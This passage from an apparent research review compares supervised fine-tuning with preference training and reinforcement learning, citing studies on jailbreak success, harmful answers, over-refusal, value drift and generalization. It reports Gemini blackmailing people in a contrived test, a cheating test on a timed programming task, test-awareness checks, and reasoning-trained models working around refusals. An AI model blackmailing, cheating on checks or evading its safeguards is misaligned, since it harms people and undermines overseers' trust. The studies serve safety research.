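Nearly all of this evidence is based on how often people or judge models prefer one answer to another. Preference training, unlike SFT, optimizes directly for that result. This advantage is legitimate if a developer wants a model to write what users like. It also makes the success of LIMA and the fine-tuned GPT-4o models more impressive, since they used SFT and did well on a test that favours preference training. But if the training preferences and the test share a bias, a model can win by exploiting it.

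Length is the clearest case, and corrections like Stiennon and colleagues' can remove much of its effect. A mismatch between what raters reward and what developers want is harder to detect. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, labelers were happy with summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers closely, until labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This made the labels more consistent, but the same standard then guided both the training and the test. InstructGPT's second group of raters was a better check, although new raters can still share a general preference for long or familiar text.

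Judge models have this problem too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour longer answers, text they can easily predict and, in creative writing, a typical AI style. It also reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes which writing it prefers as a judge. If so, replacing a preference-trained judge with an earlier version of the same model would do little to remove a bias towards predictable writing.

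The result can also depend on whose preferences count. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers judging quality slightly preferred AI passages written from instructions alone, while trained writers chose the human passage nearly three times in four. General readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. An average over such readers hides many different tastes, and training on their choices could push a model further towards a style that experts dislike.

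A comparison between two answers can't measure variety, because the rater sees only one answer from each model. If one model always tells its best joke and another rotates among ten that are nearly as good, the first will win more comparisons, even though someone who asks for a joke every morning would soon prefer the second.

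## When data and starting model are matched, how much difference remains?

Most of the comparisons so far changed several factors at once. Stiennon and colleagues' SFT model was trained on hurried demonstrations, Meade and colleagues' models came from different developers, and Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o that already had preference training. A smaller group of experiments holds more factors constant, and in most of them the gap between SFT and preference training is narrower.

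### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test would start both methods from the same pretrained model and train them on the same prompts, including any adversarial ones, with answers from the same writers. Both would train for long enough, with settings tuned separately for each. The evaluation should cover attacks and over-refusal, and use a judge that played no part in choosing the training data.

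"The same data" can mean several things. With 10,000 preference pairs, DPO learns from 20,000 answers, while SFT on the winners learns from 10,000. Adding the losing answers to SFT would train the model to copy them, so researchers usually match the pairs and accept that SFT uses only half the answers. The judge's choices then shape both models, which leaves the negative signal as the main difference among the four ingredients. Reinforcement learning is harder to match because the model keeps writing new answers during training. With eight attempts at each of 10,000 prompts, it learns from 80,000 answers.

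None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

### Copying the winners or comparing the pairs

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) came close to a matched comparison for safety in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They started from an early version of Aya 23, an instruction-trained multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. They built preference pairs in six languages and had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each. About 15% of the prompts were designed to draw out harmful answers, and two larger models each answered these. The rest were ordinary requests, each with one answer translated from an existing preference dataset and another from one of the larger models.

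They then used the pairs in three ways: SFT on the winning answers, DPO on the pairs, and SFT followed by DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 and native speakers classified answers to new harmful prompts as harmful. The last column shows how often each model's answers to ordinary requests beat the starting model's.

| Training | Harmful, GPT-4 | Harmful, people | Wins on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
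| None | 30.8% | 56.7% | – |
| SFT on winners | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48% |
| SFT on winners, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71% |

SFT alone gave the fewest harmful answers according to both kinds of judge. Adding DPO mainly improved ordinary answers, and that gain is not due to comparisons alone, because the model with both stages also had more training.

The choice of answers to copy mattered too. When Aakanksha and colleagues fine-tuned on a random answer from each pair instead of the one GPT-4 preferred, safety was worse by 7.4% with the mixed data and 12.2% with harmful prompts alone. So GPT-4's preferences made the model safer through SFT.

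However, the ranking changed when the harmful training prompts covered only culturally specific harms. SFT followed by DPO then gave harmful answers to about 8% of the test prompts, compared with 11% for SFT. The experiment also tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and did not measure over-refusal.

### ORPO and five other objectives

Combining the two losses in a single stage is another option. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a comparison to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write it as

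$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the comparison. The standard version compares the odds of the two answers, $p/(1-p)$, instead of their probabilities, which explains the name.

ORPO's SFT term penalizes the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely, which DPO's loss doesn't always do. Suppose the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, and training halves both. The ratio between them is still 2, so DPO's loss doesn't change, but ORPO's SFT term rises from 1.61 to 2.30.

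Vennemeyer and colleagues used ORPO to study how a model loses safety it already has. They fine-tuned released chat models on harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using six objectives. Besides SFT, DPO and ORPO, these were:

- **KL-regularized fine-tuning:** a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
- **Conditional fine-tuning:** a marker in the prompt that tells the model whether to answer safely.
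- **Inoculation prompting:** SFT in which some prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour, so that the model learns to link it to such requests.

Each model faced five kinds of jailbreak prompt. After brief training, vulnerability hardly differed between objectives. With more training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B became steadily easier to break under both SFT and DPO, while its vulnerability grew least under ORPO. DPO did poorly even though its rejected answers included unsafe ones, so showing the model which answers to avoid was not enough to preserve its robustness.

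The average results are much closer together. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate, averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularized | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
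| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 percentage points, so the objectives are nearly indistinguishable outside mathematics. Averaging over all training lengths hides some of the later divergence. Even so, KL-regularized training, which the paper describes as protective, has the highest figure for mathematics.

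ORPO also left the model worse at mathematics than inoculation prompting, which uses only the SFT loss. After the longest training on mathematics, the model solved 60.0% of problems with ORPO and 73.5% with inoculation prompting. The attack success rates were close, at 8.7% and 9.3% respectively, so changing the prompts protected the model almost as well as comparing answers.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

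A model can learn only from the differences between the two answers in a preference pair. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects the opinions models express on subjects such as immigration and abortion. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one of two public datasets and then applied preference training. During training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

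SFT changed the models' stances early and strongly. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The models were copying the stances in their data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

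Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then caused little or no change, but their figures include some larger shifts. With UltraFeedback, DPO shifted no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics they list in detail. But PPO raised support on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, raised it by 27. Both shifts are larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration.

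Their explanation for the smaller shifts is that the winning and losing answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always marked the same side as the winner. When the supportive side won, these methods changed Llama-3-3B's support on immigration as follows:

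| Method | Change in support |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points |
| SimPO | +15 points |
| DPO | +53 points |

When the opposing side won, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because SFT had left it leaning towards support. PPO again barely changed the model, probably because of its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

So preference data can override SFT if the pairs contrast strongly and the algorithm lets the model change enough. The experiment doesn't show that comparisons were necessary, because it didn't include a model fine-tuned only on the winning answers from the same set. SFT also had an advantage because it was applied first, when the pretrained model had no settled way of answering.

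### Gemini without reinforcement learning

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the contribution of SFT in a commercial system. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), they took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied only the SFT stage, using Gemini's own data. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered:

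- unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful
- choices in single-prompt dilemmas, and whether the model realized that it was in a test
- cheating on a programming task scored by a timing script
- unwanted behaviour in answers to 50,000 anonymized user prompts.

The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" results. This surprised the team, who had expected later training to matter more. They caution that this similarity may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

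The design improves on most earlier experiments by using the same starting model throughout, one that has had no preference training. But the answers in the SFT data may come from models that have had it. In that case, the result would show that SFT can pass on the effects of preference training, which is useful to a developer, but not that SFT could have produced those effects on its own.

The tests also don't measure calibration or include long conversations with an attacker, and each dilemma is a single prompt. Meade and colleagues' SFT models looked safe on ordinary harmful prompts but failed under a targeted search for attacks. The two versions of Gemini could differ in a similar way without these tests showing it.

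The comparison is also limited because it removes all the later training together. If Google aimed its reinforcement learning mainly at reasoning and coding, leaving it out would have little effect on safety, even if preference training aimed at safety could have a large effect.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT causes a fault, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. In a follow-up post, the Google DeepMind team reports that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three faults of the SFT-only Gemini:

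- **Date confusion:** it doubted that the year was really 2026.
- **Blackmail:** it threatened people in a highly contrived test scenario.
- **Negative emotion:** it expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.

To find the source of these behaviors, researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only which model wrote the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 did, or when the answers were Olmo's originals, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher model made little difference.

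This supports the objection that Gemini's SFT data could carry the effects of earlier training, since a model can inherit habits that nobody meant to teach it. The transfer was not exact, though, as students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

The team then looked at the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date:

| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
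|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Replacing the answers fixed the fault, but deleting them did not. The same was true of blackmail, with 540 prompts that involved role play. Deletion may have failed because milder examples elsewhere in the data are enough to teach the behaviour. Or the model may infer a general character from all the examples and do what that character would do where examples are missing.

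Developers may therefore need to give a model examples of what to do instead. SFT can supply these without any comparisons, provided that some teacher lacks the fault. The team notes that reinforcement learning is one way to produce such a teacher, and that it is then easier to pass on the good behaviour by SFT.

### Open models, stage by stage

Open projects let researchers see at which training stage a change happens. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes SFT, preference tuning and RLVR as separate stages, and Olmo 3 follows the same order. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage. The table gives the share of harmful requests from two collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, that drew an answer Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe. The Think models, unlike the Instruct models, write out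 their reasoning before they answer.

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and DPO made both models less safe on both tests. For the Instruct model, DPO added only about ten unsafe responses across 436 requests on SORRY-Bench. It added about 50 across 1,200 on AILuminate, which is harder to attribute to chance.

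The Olmo team used DPO mainly to improve reasoning, and it reduced some of the safety that SFT had provided. That doesn't mean comparisons are bad for safety when safety is the goal of the training. The rise in sycophantic agreement after Olmo 3's DPO stage looks like a similar side effect. Latif and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in the Olmo models, so the SFT version's low score may be partly due to refusing too much.

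With reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained Olmo model, training on instruction following cut unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 10.3%, but training on general tasks raised them to 55.7%. The effect on safety depended more on what the reward measured than on the use of reinforcement learning.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) lists two figures, B and H, for each stage. These appear to be the percentages of benign and harmful requests that a model refused.

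| Model | Pretrained or base: B, H | SFT: B, H | DPO: B, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4, 86.2 | 16.5, 92.3 | 16.3, 88.1 |
| Llama | 10.6, 79.6 | 22.0, 92.8 | 31.3, 96.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5, 71.1 | 22.6, 92.8 | 17.9, 86.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3, 69.9 | 18.6, 92.4 | 13.7, 89.5 |

If that reading is right, DPO made Llama refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and made the other three models refuse fewer of both. DPO would then have affected the models' willingness to refuse more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

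The case for a preference stage is stronger for the quality of ordinary answers. *Olmo 3* applied the same final reinforcement-learning recipe to its SFT model and its DPO model. On tasks that the rewards targeted directly, the two often ended up with similar scores. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, the DPO model started ahead and kept its lead, so reinforcement learning on checked answers did not make up for the missing preference stage. However, the DPO model had extra training, and AlpacaEval rewards the kind of answer that preference data trains models to give.

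### Does SFT only memorize?

A common reply to results like Gemini's is that SFT works only on cases that resemble its training data. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave this view its slogan in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

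| Task under the new rules | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT almost eliminated the model's ability to navigate under the new rules. Chu and colleagues still found it useful as a first step, because it taught the model a stable answer format that made reinforcement learning possible.

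Their rewards came from a program that checked the answers, so the result is evidence for learning from a model's own attempts, but not direct evidence about preferences. The same limit applies to the papers that have since disputed it.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many SFT models weren't trained for long enough. They fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and had become worse at some tasks. With further training, most of its scores in other subjects recovered and then rose above the starting level.

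The table shows results on tests outside mathematics. The runs in the second and third rows used the same batch size and number of training steps, so they differ only in whether the model saw many examples once or fewer examples eight times.

| Training | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 examples, one pass | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
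| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 20,000 short human-written solutions, eight passes | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

The model in the last row was trained on the same problems as the full set, but with shorter solutions of mixed quality, and it became worse at all three tasks. A smaller version, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the long reasoning. An experiment with a small model, poor demonstrations or a short run could therefore find that SFT generalizes badly when the set-up is the cause.

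Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO from the same starting model, with the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and GRPO depends heavily on the design of its reward.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of data instead. Comparisons often give both methods the same number of questions, but in their experiment reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each question, while SFT used one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per question did worse.

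Trained on as many correct answers as the other model had produced, about 39,000, the SFT model nearly caught up. Adding 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number of attempts, closed the remaining gap. The wrong answers may have helped because many contain sound steps before the mistake. The result shows that the model could generalize without a loss that lowers the probability of wrong answers.

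SFT did best, beating reinforcement learning, when 90% of the training answers came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. This is the same complication as with Gemini. SFT could reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, and even improve on them, but someone had to run the reinforcement learning first.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found a large gap between reinforcement learning and SFT even with the same pretrained model and dataset. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a test of everyday common sense was 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after SFT. Using the same dataset may not make the comparison fully matched, because reinforcement learning can still sample many answers to each question.

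They also found a small set of features inside the models that reinforcement learning had strengthened. Switching these off made the trained model worse at other tasks, and amplifying them in the pretrained model made it better. Part of the ability was evidently there before either kind of training.

A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning skips questions that are too hard. The formula for GRPO's relative scores shows why:

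$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta}$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for answer $k$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_k$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, whereas SFT still trains on it.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that handle images in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name objects in photographs, then tested it on drawings and other artistic versions. Training only on photographs the model had got wrong in all eight attempts lowered its accuracy on the artistic images by 14 points. Training on those it sometimes got right raised that accuracy by about one point. With the hardest examples removed, SFT did better on unfamiliar images than reinforcement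 learning on the full set. Gekhman and colleagues' result with unknown facts is similar, since there too the harm came from training a model to give answers it had no basis for.

Training that generalizes well can also make a model less safe. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, training on long reasoning improved coding and science but also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning reduced safety much less. The models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and they did the same with their tendency to refuse. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67% of responses after training with the reasoning, 31% after training without it, and 6% before training.

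SFT may not be the cause of this. Latif and colleagues switched the thinking mode of released Qwen3 models on and off, with no training in between, and the unsafe rate was higher with thinking on at all four sizes they tested. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 32% to 41%.
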